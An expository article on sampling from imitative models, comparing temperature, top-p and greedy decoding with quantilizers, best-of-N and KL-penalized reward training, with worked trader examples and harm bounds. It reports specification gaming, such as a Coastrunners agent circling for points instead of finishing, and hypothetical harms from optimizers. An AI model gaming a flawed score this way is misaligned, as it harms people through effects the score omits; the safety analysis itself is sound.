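# Likelihood sharpening and utility-based selection in sampling from models of human behaviour

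## What are the two ways of selecting from a model of human behaviour?

An imitative model assigns a probability to each thing a person might write or do next. It could be a language model trained only on human text, or a model trained on records of conduct, such as trades or moves in a game. The simplest way to choose an action from the model is to draw at random according to these probabilities. People who want to be more selective can do so in two ways. Likelihood sharpening favours actions to which the model already gives a high probability, as a low "temperature" setting on a chatbot does. Utility-based selection uses a separate score for how well each action would turn out, and favours the high scorers. The quantilizer, a design from AI safety research, is a cautious form of utility-based selection, and best-of-N sampling is a related method in common use.

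### Selecting by likelihood

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) sets out the mathematics. Given any text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human text in the training corpus as probable as possible. No term in that objective depends on whether the text is true, so a text with high probability is typical but not necessarily correct. It is wise or useful only to the extent that typical human writing is.

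At each step, the model outputs a probability for every possible token. As Aboulalaâ stresses, it does not output a "best" token, so picking one requires a separate rule. Suppose a model that imitates stock traders gives, on a particular morning, 0.6 to *hold*, 0.3 to *buy* and 0.1 to *borrow* (to borrow money and buy more than one can afford). These three probabilities, before any selection, are the base distribution, written p. Drawing at random from p would select *borrow* on one such morning in ten, about as often as real traders do if the model is accurate.

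Plain drawing is likely to introduce mistakes into long texts. Aboulalaâ supposes that 3 percent of the probability at each step is on implausible tokens. A text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. This is why there is interest in sharpening, which is any change to the base distribution that moves probability toward what was already likely.

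Temperature is the standard tool for this. A temperature setting T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the traders' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. Holding was six times as likely as borrowing and is now thirty-six times as likely. The actions keep the same ranking, and none falls to zero probability at any temperature above zero. As T approaches zero, the distribution approaches (1, 0, 0). Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. A setting of 1 leaves the base distribution unchanged, and higher settings flatten it.

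Deployed systems often use a less extreme temperature than the examples suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give developers a default of 1.0, according to Aboulalaâ, while DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for its open-weight model. Developers can no longer change the temperature on several frontier models.

Sharpening optimizes an objective. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding and temperature sampling as solutions to one maximization problem, which balances the model's expected score for a token against a regularizer, a term that restrains the choice. For temperature sampling, the regularizer is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Sampling at temperature T uses the next-token distribution that maximizes the expected log-probability plus T times the entropy. At T = 0 the entropy term vanishes, leaving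 greedy decoding. The objective depends only on the model's own probabilities and the spread of the choice, so it does not include the traders' profit.

### One token at a time, or the whole text at once

Low temperature sharpens the distribution of each token separately, which differs from favouring likely texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. Sharpening whole texts requires the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power alpha greater than 1 and then rescales once, over all texts. The corresponding temperature is 1/alpha, so alpha = 2 corresponds to T = 0.5.

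We can show the difference using a language with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and texts two tokens long. Suppose the base distribution gives *ab* a probability of 0.44, *ba* and *bb* 0.28 each, and *aa* zero, and let alpha be 2.

| Text | Base distribution | Each token sharpened (T = 0.5) | Whole text sharpened (alpha = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

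The right-hand column comes from squaring the three text probabilities, which gives 0.1936, 0.0784 and 0.0784, and dividing each by their sum. A text then starts with *a* about 55 percent of the time. Token-by-token sharpening instead squares the first-token probabilities, 0.44 for *a* and 0.56 for *b*, to get 0.1936 and 0.3136, so *a* comes first about 38 percent of the time. Squaring doesn't change the second token's probabilities, because *b* always follows *a*, and the two tokens are equally likely after an opening *b*. The lower temperature has therefore made *ab*, the single most likely text, less likely than it was before. Greedy decoding always opens with *b*, so it can never produce *ab*.

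Karan and Du attribute the difference to the order of two operations. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the total to the power alpha. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete continuation to the power alpha, then adds up the results. It therefore gives more weight than low-temperature sampling does to tokens that lead to a few likely continuations, and less to tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

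*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives an exact formula for this difference. The odds of token a against token b are larger under whole-text sharpening than under the other method by a factor of exp((alpha − 1)(H_b − H_a)), where H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies (a family of measures of spread) of what follows each token. In the example, a has one continuation, so its entropy is 0, and b has two equally likely continuations, so its entropy is log 2. The factor is therefore 2, which matches the odds in the table, about 1.23 under whole-text sharpening and 0.62 under the other method.

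With more continuations, the two methods can produce almost entirely different texts. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) gives an example with texts only two tokens long. The first token is *a* with probability 1/11 or *b* with probability 10/11. *a* has a single continuation, while *b* has 10,000 equally likely ones. With alpha = 2, token-by-token sharpening chooses *a* first about 1 percent of the time, and whole-text sharpening does so about 99 percent of the time.

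Exact whole-text sharpening takes a great deal of computation because it requires summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by writing a draft, then repeatedly rewriting it from a random point onward and accepting or rejecting each rewrite according to the relative probabilities of the two versions. This procedure made small models markedly better at mathematics and coding without any reward. Both methods use only the imitative model's probabilities.

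### Selecting by outcome: the quantilizer

Selection by outcome needs a utility function, which scores how good an action's expected outcome is and has to be supplied from outside the imitative model. The score will usually leave things out, and an agent that simply maximizes it will accept any amount of harm to them. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a real case in which a program trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling tightly to hit the same boost repeatedly and never completed the race.

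Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an answer, in a post that GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page dates to 28 September 2015 and in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. The idea is to let human conduct stand in for what the utility function omits. A q-quantilizer, for some fraction q between 0 and 1, chooses as follows:

1. Rank the possible actions by expected utility, best first.
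2. Go down the ranking until the actions passed have a combined probability of q under the base distribution p.
3. Draw one of those actions at random in proportion to p. Each has probability p(a)/q, except that the last one on the list gets only whatever is left over.

A 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the best tenth of what people would do. A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates people, and as q shrinks toward zero it picks the best action that people would ever take, as Carey notes. The fraction is measured by probability, not by the number of options, so a thousand outlandish schemes with a combined probability of one in a million take up one millionth of the distribution, however well they score.

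In the trader example, a utility function of expected profit ranks borrowing first, buying second and holding last. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 gives borrowing a probability of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Buying gets the remaining 0.5, which is below its ceiling of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and holding gets nothing. If borrowing does 100 units of damage to other people, which expected profit does not count, the average damage is 10 units for draws from the base distribution and 50 for draws from the quantilizer.

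That is five times as much, and five is 1/q. Taylor's cost bound generalizes this to any non-negative cost function: the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from p. The multiple is 10 for the best tenth and 100 for the best hundredth. The bound applies even if the costs are unknown. It holds because the quantilizer gives no action a probability above p(a)/q, so the sum of each action's probability times its cost is at most 1/q times the same sum under p.

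The converse also holds, and it sets quantilizers apart from other cautious rules. Suppose a rule for choosing actions obeys the bound for every possible cost function. For any action a, consider the cost function that equals 1 for a and 0 for every other action. The expected cost under the rule is then the probability that the rule chooses a, and the expected cost under p is p(a). By the bound, the rule therefore chooses a with probability at most p(a)/q. If people would never take an action, p(a) = 0, so the rule never chooses it either.

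To maximize expected utility under these ceilings, a rule gives the best action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other allocation gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its ceiling. Moving that probability to the higher-ranked action raises the expected utility, or leaves it unchanged if the two tie. The ceilings of the best actions add up to exactly 1 when their combined probability under p reaches q, so the result is the q-quantilizer. If nothing is known about the hidden costs except that the base distribution keeps them low, no rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

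The guarantee is relative to p, so any fault in p carries over to it. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains the assumption with a teacher who may forget to include some failures in the reward but should not omit the mistakes that he or she often makes. The guarantee also depends on the hidden effects being costs. If ordinary actions also bring large unseen benefits, a quantilizer may stop taking those actions, and Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Repeated choices also loosen the bound. Two separate choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions up to 100 times as likely as under p, so the bound for a harm that depends on the pair rises from 10 times its expected level under p to 100 times. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

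### Best-of-N

Nobody can rank every possible text, so a quantilizer over texts needs an approximation. The usual one is best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the model, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The score generally comes from a reward model, which *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes as a function typically trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, to judge qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) traces the standard form of best-of-N sampling to Cobbe and colleagues, who generated many solutions to each mathematics problem and ranked them with a trained verifier.

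The link to quantilizers is that N plays the part of 1/q. Best-of-N can only return an output that turned up in one of the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times p(a). The ceiling is the same as a quantilizer's with q = 1/N, and the cost bound follows from it in the same way. But the selection is looser. Best-of-10 returns something from the top tenth of the distribution only about 65 percent of the time, because in the remaining cases none of the ten draws landed there. Here are the traders again, with expected profit as the score wherever a score comes in:

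| Rule | Hold | Buy | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Developers can also use reward training, which adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs score well. This usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the base distribution p. With a penalty of strength beta, the ideal result multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/beta) and rescales, as Aboulalaâ sets out. The penalty discourages large departures from p, but it doesn't cap the increase in any single output's probability at a fixed factor of N or 1/q. All of these methods can do damage if they optimize hard for a flawed score.

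### Two explanations of moderation

A sharpened imitator and a quantilizer with a large q can both be moderate, in the sense that neither is likely to do things that people hardly ever do. The proposed explanation, which still has to be tested against the definitions and the experiments, is that they are moderate for different reasons. A quantilizer selects for outcomes, but the probability of any action a is capped at p(a)/q, which limits how far that selection can go. A sharpened imitator, on this view, is moderate because it does not select for outcomes at all, so low temperature would not be a rough form of quantilization with likelihood in place of utility.

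A numerical ceiling should hold whatever the score rewards. Moderation that depends on the absence of a goal has no numerical limit, and it could disappear if the model acquired a goal some other way, for instance from the people whose behaviour it imitates or from earlier reward training.

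## Does low-temperature sampling meet the definition of a quantilizer?

A quantilizer ranks actions by a utility function and draws from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so the answer depends on what may serve as the utility function. If utility is the probability that the imitative model gives to each action, greedy decoding is a quantilizer, and so is top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens. Sampling at a temperature between 0 and 1 usually is not, although it gives the same results as picking a quantilizer at random from a fixed list. If utility has to measure how well an action turns out, as in Taylor's design, none of these methods is a quantilizer, except where the most likely actions are also the best.

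For a single choice, the traders' base distribution gives *hold* a probability of 0.6, *buy* 0.3 and *borrow* 0.1. Ranking these actions by probability puts holding first and borrowing last, the reverse of their ranking by expected profit. Ranking by log probability gives the same order as ranking by probability, and a quantilizer uses only the order.

### Greedy decoding and top-p sampling

Holding has a probability of 0.6, so for any q up to 0.6 the top fraction contains only holding, and the quantilizer always holds, as greedy decoding does. At q = 0.7 the two rules differ, because the quantilizer buys about one time in seven. In general, greedy decoding is a q-quantilizer for every q up to the probability of the mode, the single most probable action.

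If two actions tie for the highest probability, Taylor's definition splits the selection probability between them, while greedy decoding has to pick one. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) recovers greedy decoding from an optimization problem by adding a tie-breaking rule. Adding the same rule to the quantilizer's ranking makes the quantilizer match greedy decoding when there are ties.

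Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They attributed the incoherence of plain sampling to tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up too often. Their rule keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a cutoff, drops the rest, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. (The "p" in "top-p" is the cutoff, not the base distribution.) In the traders example, a cutoff of 0.9 keeps holding and buying, which total exactly 0.9, and the new probabilities are 0.667, 0.333 and 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.9 gives the same three numbers.

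When the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, top-p sampling is still exactly a quantilizer, but its q is higher than the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.8, holding alone does not reach the cutoff, so top-p sampling includes all of buying and again gives probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. A quantilizer with q = 0.8 includes only part of buying, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Holtzman and colleagues divide by the total probability of the actions kept, here 0.9, rather than by the cutoff, so top-p sampling at 0.8 is a quantilizer with q = 0.9. The effective q is never below the cutoff, and it changes a little from token to token.

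Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, is also a quantilizer, but its q varies from one token to the next. If k is 40, q may be close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next word, and may be small when hundreds of continuations are reasonable. Holtzman and colleagues used this variation as one of their arguments for top-p sampling. Aboulalaâ reports that top-p has since largely replaced top-k.

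### Temperatures between zero and one

Low-temperature sampling differs from a quantilizer in its multipliers, where an action's multiplier is its new probability divided by its old one. A quantilizer gives every action inside the top fraction q a multiplier of 1/q and every action outside it a multiplier of 0. An action at the boundary, or a group of actions tied there, gets a single multiplier between 0 and 1/q. A quantilizer therefore has at most two different nonzero multipliers.

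Sampling at temperature T multiplies the probability of action a by p(a)^(1/T − 1)/Z, where Z is the normalizing sum. Below T = 1 the exponent is positive, so the multiplier increases with p(a) and is above zero for every action that people ever take. For the traders at T = 0.5, Z is 0.46 and the multipliers are 1.304, 0.652 and 0.217. A quantilizer can have at most two different positive multipliers, however it ranks the actions, so no utility function would make this rule a quantilizer. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens may have tens of thousands of different multipliers.

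The argument holds only when there are at least three distinct probabilities. With only two, low-temperature sampling does meet the definition. For example, if a yes-or-no choice has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, sampling at T = 0.5 changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, which is the distribution a quantilizer with q = 5/6 produces.

Developers often apply temperature first and then a top-p cutoff, as Aboulalaâ notes. For the traders, a temperature of 0.5 followed by a cutoff of 0.9 removes borrowing and leaves probabilities of 0.8 for holding and 0.2 for buying. This is a quantilizer on the original distribution, with q = 0.75, but only because two actions survive. If three actions with different probabilities survived, the combination would have three different positive multipliers and would fail for the same reason as temperature alone.

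| Rule | Multiplier for hold | Multiplier for buy | Multiplier for borrow | Quantilizer on p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.667 | 0 | 0 | Yes, any q up to 0.6 |
| Top-p, cutoff 0.9 | 1.111 | 1.111 | 0 | Yes, q = 0.9 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.304 | 0.652 | 0.217 | No |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0 | Yes, q = 0.75 |
| Ranking by profit, q = 0.2 | 0 | 1.667 | 5 | Yes, q = 0.2 |

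### Temperature as a mixture of quantilizers

Low-temperature sampling is exactly equivalent to using a quantilizer that ranks by likelihood, with q picked at random before each choice. Sampling at T = 0.5, for example, is identical to drawing from p itself (q = 1) 22 percent of the time, drawing from the top 90 percent 39 percent of the time, and taking the mode the remaining 39 percent.

We can find these weights by working up from the bottom of the ranking. Only plain draws can produce borrowing, and they multiply its probability by 1, so their weight must equal borrowing's overall multiplier, 0.217. Buying has a multiplier of 0.652, and plain draws contribute 0.217 of that. The remaining 0.435 comes from draws from the top 90 percent, which multiply probabilities by 1/0.9, so their weight is 0.435 × 0.9, or 0.391. Holding has a multiplier of 1.304, and these two kinds of draw contribute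 0.652 of that. The remaining 0.652 comes from choosing the mode, which multiplies holding's probability by 1/0.6, so its weight is 0.652 × 0.6, again 0.391.

The method works for any number of actions. The weight on drawing from the top k actions is the drop in the multiplier between action k and action k + 1, times the combined probability of the top k. No weight is negative, because the multipliers never increase down the ranking. Lowering the temperature moves weight toward the mode, which makes small values of q more frequent but does not set q to a single value. At T = 0.25, the weights are under 1 percent on the plain draw, 17 percent on the top 90 percent, and 82 percent on the mode.

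This gives little support to the idea that low temperature is a rough form of quantilization, because any rule whose multipliers fall along the ranking is a mixture of this kind. Best-of-5 with expected profit as the score also qualifies. It is equivalent to a plain draw 13 percent of the time, a draw from the most profitable 40 percent for 63 percent of the time, and borrowing for the remaining 24 percent. If any ranking is allowed, every rule that sticks to actions people sometimes take is a mixture of quantilizers, since one can always rank the actions by the rule's own multipliers. Even a rule that borrowed on 98 mornings out of 100 would qualify. Low temperature is distinctive in that it ranks actions by likelihood.

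The results so far apply to single choices. Choosing each token greedily may not produce a quantilizer that ranks whole texts by likelihood. In the two-token language described earlier, greedy decoding never produces the most likely text. The power distribution treats each whole text as one action, so the results for temperature also apply to it. It is a mixture of quantilizers over texts, but it is not a quantilizer when the texts have three or more distinct probabilities.

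### Likelihood as a reward

Reward training gives a second way to describe sharpening as maximizing a score. Training with a KL penalty maximizes the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the base probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum is the distribution given earlier, proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/beta), where r(x) is the reward for output x.

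*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that this distribution, π\*, is the unique optimum of the training objective. Let Z be the constant that makes π\* sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = beta × (log π\* − log p + log Z). If we substitute this into the objective for a distribution π, the log p terms cancel, leaving beta × log Z minus beta times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest only at π\*.

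In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) then choose the reward beta(alpha − 1) log p(x). Dividing by beta and exponentiating gives p(x)^(alpha − 1), and multiplying by p(x) gives p(x)^alpha, so the optimum is the power distribution. Beta does not affect the optimum because it scales the reward and the penalty equally. Talwar and colleagues use this identity to train a model directly toward the power distribution.

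For the traders with alpha = 2 and beta = 1, the rewards are the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or about −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Training to the optimum yields probabilities of 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Borrowing has the lowest reward because few traders do it, and the calculation does not include its effect on their savings.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the simpler reward log p(x) and keeps beta adjustable. The optimal distribution is then proportional to p(x)^(1 + 1/beta), which concentrates on the mode as beta approaches zero. The paper calls log p a "self-reward" because it comes from the model rather than from outside feedback, and describes greedy and low-temperature decoding as token-level heuristics for maximizing it.

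The identity also explains why likelihood leads to a smooth reweighting in one case and a sharp cut in another. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of penalties for moving away from a base distribution. The KL penalty is at one end of the family, and at the other end is a penalty that depends only on the largest multiplier that any action receives. If the largest multiplier is 1/q, the q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected score, whatever the score is, by the same argument that proves quantilizers optimal. The designer therefore chooses the score and the penalty separately.

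| Score | KL penalty | Limit on the largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Power distribution (for a single choice, low temperature) | Greedy decoding, top-p sampling |
| Expected outcome | Ordinary reward training | Taylor's quantilizer |

Low-temperature sampling differs from Taylor's quantilizer in both respects. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling differ from a quantilizer only in the score, so whether they count as quantilizers depends on whether likelihood can serve as the score.

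### What may count as a utility function

Some definitions of a quantilizer allow outputs to be ranked by likelihood. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn gives a quantilizer three components: a base distribution of outputs that we consider normal, a fraction q, and an ordering over outputs, "e.g. a utility or loss function". Likelihood provides an ordering, and it fits the loss function example because language models are trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood of text. By this definition, greedy decoding and top-p sampling are quantilizers. Sampling at T = 0.5 still isn't one, because it multiplies the probabilities of the outputs it keeps by different amounts.

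One mathematical point in favour of the broad reading is that the cap of p(a)/q on each action's probability, which implies the cost bound, holds for any ranking. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* similarly argues that decoding rules in general differ only in what they optimize and under which constraints.

The dispute is largely about what they optimize, however, and Jermyn's own argument depends on it. Jermyn has in mind an agent that draws many samples for a task and returns the best one. Jermyn mainly concludes that there is a trade-off, because a smaller q makes actions more powerful but also less likely under the base distribution, and so potentially more dangerous. The traders show this trade-off when they rank by profit. The average base probability of the chosen action falls from 0.46 for plain draws to 0.2 at q = 0.2 and 0.1 at q = 0.1. When they rank by likelihood,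 it rises from 0.46 to 0.5 at q = 0.9 and 0.6 at q = 0.6. Selecting harder by likelihood makes the chosen actions more normal, so the trade-off that Jermyn worries about cannot arise in that form.

Taylor's definition allows more utility functions than it was intended to cover. It ranks actions by expected utility, the average of a utility U(a, W) over the possible states W of the world. MIRI, in announcing Taylor's paper, describes the utility function as directing the agent toward "intuitively desirable outcomes in novel ways". The algebra also allows a U that ignores W, such as log p(a), but then averaging over states of the world has no effect. Suppose the cost of borrowing doubles overnight and traders have not yet heard. An agent that knew this would rank borrowing lower by expected profit, but a ranking by likelihood would stay the same until the traders found out and changed their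 behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, offer a way to make the difference precise by studying how an agent's choice changes when the utilities of two outcomes are swapped. In one of their examples, a game of Pac-Man can end in death by ghost, a cherry or an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. A maximizer chooses death, but it chooses the cherry if the utilities of those two outcomes are swapped. They prove that quantilizers can be redirected in a similar way, as can agents that draw several options and take the best. For most assignments of utility, such agents favour the larger set of outcomes, which in Pac-Man means staying alive.

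A sharpened imitator does not take a utility function as input. If someone's utility function swapped the values of profit and ruin, the low-temperature trader would still hold 78 percent of the time. A developer can redirect a language model with a new prompt, but this replaces p without changing the rule for selecting from p. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about quantilizers also assumes a uniform base distribution. All options are equally likely under that distribution, so ranking them by likelihood would give no basis for selecting among them.

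If we treat log-likelihood as a utility function, a low-temperature imitator is better described as a Boltzmann-rational agent whose only aim is to do what is likely. Boltzmann-rational agents, which Turner and Tadepalli also include, choose each option with probability proportional to exp(utility/T). With log p as the utility, exp(log p/T) is p^(1/T), which is exactly temperature sampling.

The optimality theorem loses the most value when log-likelihood is used as the utility function. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem is the important part of the work on quantilizers, since KL penalties already keep a model close to a safe policy. It is still true that no rule with the same cost guarantee achieves more expected utility. But the theorem now implies that top-p sampling at 0.9 achieves the highest average log-likelihood among all rules that multiply no trader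 action's probability by more than 1/0.9, which is useful only if somebody wants typical trades.

If we can choose any utility function, the definition also admits far too many rules. Aboulalaâ describes typical sampling, a method due to Meister and colleagues that is designed to avoid the mode. It keeps tokens whose negative log-probability is close to its average, the entropy. The traders' entropy is about 0.90, and buying has the closest negative log-probability, at 1.20. With a tolerance of 0.35, typical sampling keeps only buying. This is a quantilizer with q = 0.3, under a utility function that favours actions whose negative log-probability is close to the entropy. More generally, any rule that keeps a set of actions and rescales their probabilities is a quantilizer, because we can assign a utility of 1 to the actions in the set and 0 to the rest. Always borrowing qualifies with q =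 0.1. Rules that always hold, always buy or always borrow are therefore all quantilizers of the same traders, so calling a rule a quantilizer doesn't distinguish between them.

This is a version of the familiar objection that any behaviour maximizes some function. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* discusses a human example, the advice of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to practise pluralism and moderation instead of maximizing. The post replies that if moderation leads to more utility, choosing it is still utility optimization, over strategies instead of actions. This reply is consistent, but under it almost nothing would count as declining to optimize. Quantilization is slightly more demanding than maximization in this respect, since no utility function makes temperature sampling a quantilizer.

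Korbak and colleagues object similarly to calling training with a KL penalty "reinforcement learning". They call this label "just a redescription" that is correct for one choice of reward but does not justify that choice. As evidence, they note that maximizing reward without the penalty makes the model collapse onto the few highest-scoring texts, while some methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success.

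In Taylor's design, one can replace the traders with more careful ones and keep the profit function, or keep the traders and rank by something other than profit. Sharpening does not allow this separation, because the base distribution and the score are both p, so changing one changes the other. Korbak and colleagues describe reward training as updating a prior belief, p, with the exponentiated reward as evidence. On this account, sharpening with alpha = 2 uses p itself as the evidence, so it counts the prior twice and adds no new information about the world.

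The narrow reading, in which a utility function has to measure something about outcomes that somebody wants, is therefore the stronger one. The score doesn't have to come from a separate model. Huang and colleagues include a model's judgement of its own answers among possible self-rewards. If the trader model estimated how each trade would turn out and ranked the trades accordingly, that would be utility-based selection.

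Likelihood can also pass the narrow test when it is a proxy for an outcome. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a "tacit assumption" in their work that the most likely response is useful. A developer who ranks answers to mathematics problems by likelihood, because likely answers tend to be correct, is using likelihood as a rough measure of correctness. Keeping only the most likely whole answers, up to a tenth of the total probability, would then be quantilization in Taylor's sense too. The same cut applied to the trader model would qualify only if common trades also tended to be profitable.

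## Does sharpening limit harm as a quantilizer does?

For a single choice, sharpening limits harm as a quantilizer does, and sometimes more tightly. Over a long output, its guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Sharpening tends to make rare harms rarer and common harms more common, so its effect depends on how likely the harmful behaviour was originally and whether it takes one form or many.

### The cost bound for one choice

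A quantilizer's cost bound follows from its largest multiplier, 1/q, and sharpening has a bound of the same kind. With exponent alpha, the multiplier of action a is p(a)^(alpha − 1)/Z, where Z is the sum of p^alpha over all actions. It is largest for the mode. If the mode has probability p_max, no action's probability grows by more than a factor of

M = p_max^(alpha − 1) / Z.

By the same reasoning as for quantilizers, the expected cost is at most M times what it was, provided that no cost is negative.

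For the traders at T = 0.5, M is 0.6/0.46, or 1.30, so the sharpened trader does at most 30 percent more harm on average than real traders do, however harmful each trade is. Under greedy decoding, M is 1/0.6, or 1.67. A quantilizer gives the same guarantees at q = 0.77 and q = 0.6, respectively.

As the temperature falls, M rises from 1 toward 1/p_max. It can't go higher, because M times p_max is the mode's new probability, which can't exceed 1. If the model gives one action a high probability, the bound is therefore tight however strongly we sharpen. If the most likely of several thousand actions has a probability of only 0.001, greedy decoding can multiply the expected harm by 1,000. The designer of a quantilizer picks q, and so knows the bound in advance. With a fixed temperature, the bound changes from one choice to the next, and we have to calculate it from p each time.

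### Long outputs

The multipliers compound over a series of independent choices. If the trader model acts on 100 mornings, the bound is 1.30^100 at T = 0.5, or about 3 × 10^11 with the unrounded multiplier, and about 1.5 × 10^22 under greedy decoding. Some harms reach these limits. Suppose a broker closes any account whose owner has held for 100 mornings in a row, and the closure badly harms the owner. Real traders would hold that long with a probability of about 7 × 10^−23. The probability rises to about 2 × 10^−11 at T = 0.5 and to 1 under greedy decoding.

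Repeated choices also loosen a quantilizer's bound, unless it treats the whole series as one choice. In Taylor's illustration, an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes the two games jointly, it draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are the best eighth of all pairs. If it quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are always above 0.875, which is true of only 1/64 of all pairs. Compared with the base distribution, a harm that comes only from those pairs is 64 times as likely under separate quantilization and 8 times as likely under joint quantilization.

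Quantilizing whole sequences therefore keeps the bound at 1/q however long the sequences are. Sharpening whole sequences doesn't, because when the choices are independent, raising the probability of a whole sequence to the power alpha is the same as raising the probability of each choice to that power. The power distribution over 100 mornings therefore has the same bound of 3 × 10^11. To keep the bound at 10 for the traders, a designer could hardly sharpen at all, with a temperature of about 0.94 over 100 mornings and about 0.994 over 1,000.

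The bound for a single choice carries over to any number of mornings if the harms add up, meaning that each morning's action does its own damage regardless of the other mornings. The expected total harm at T = 0.5 is then at most 1.30 times the total for real traders. Taylor proved the equivalent result for repeated quantilization, then gave an example of how dangerous it can be to assume that harms add up.

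In the example, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each action a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spelled out the source code of a hostile AI, the damage would be enormous, even though no trade could be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor does not expect independent quantilization to produce this sequence, but the example shows that a harm can depend entirely on the combination of actions.

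Sharpening this program would have no effect, because its two actions are equally likely. If it instead bought 51 percent of the time, greedy decoding would buy every minute, and the probability of that sequence would rise by a factor of about 10^292,000. The file would then contain a million zeros and so be unlikely to be a hostile AI, though buying a million shares could cause other harm. The bound on harm has to cover every possible harm, so it is enormous even when the sequence whose probability rises most is harmless.

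*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in which each action affects the next situation. It replaces the general unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward, which generalizes repeated quantilization with independent costs. The resulting policy can always choose its action from the current state alone. Treating cost as a penalty in the reward may suit a factory robot that breaks things one at a time, but it suits text less well, because a set of instructions can be dangerous even if no single sentence in it is.

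### Carey's argument about fixed actions

In 2019 Carey made an argument that appears to rule out greedy decoding. Suppose actions have hidden losses, and we know only that the average loss under the base distribution p is at most k. If an agent takes some action far more often than people do, an adversary who chooses the losses can put all of them on that action. An agent that always takes the same action a can then lose up to k/p(a), which has no limit if a can be arbitrarily rare. Carey applies this to agents that maximize utility or a mixture of utility and log-probability, because both tend to settle on one action. Schemes that alternate between imitating people and optimizing can have the same problem.

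Greedy decoding also settles on one action, but that action is the mode. The adversary can hurt the greedy trader only by putting the loss on holding, which real traders do 60 percent of the time. A loss above k/0.6 would push real traders' average loss above k, so the greedy trader loses at most 1.67k. A trader who always borrowed could lose 10k, and one who always followed a one-in-a-million scheme could lose a million times k. Greedy decoding thus has the best guarantee of any rule that always takes the same action. With n possible actions, the mode has probability at least 1/n, so the loss is at most n times k.

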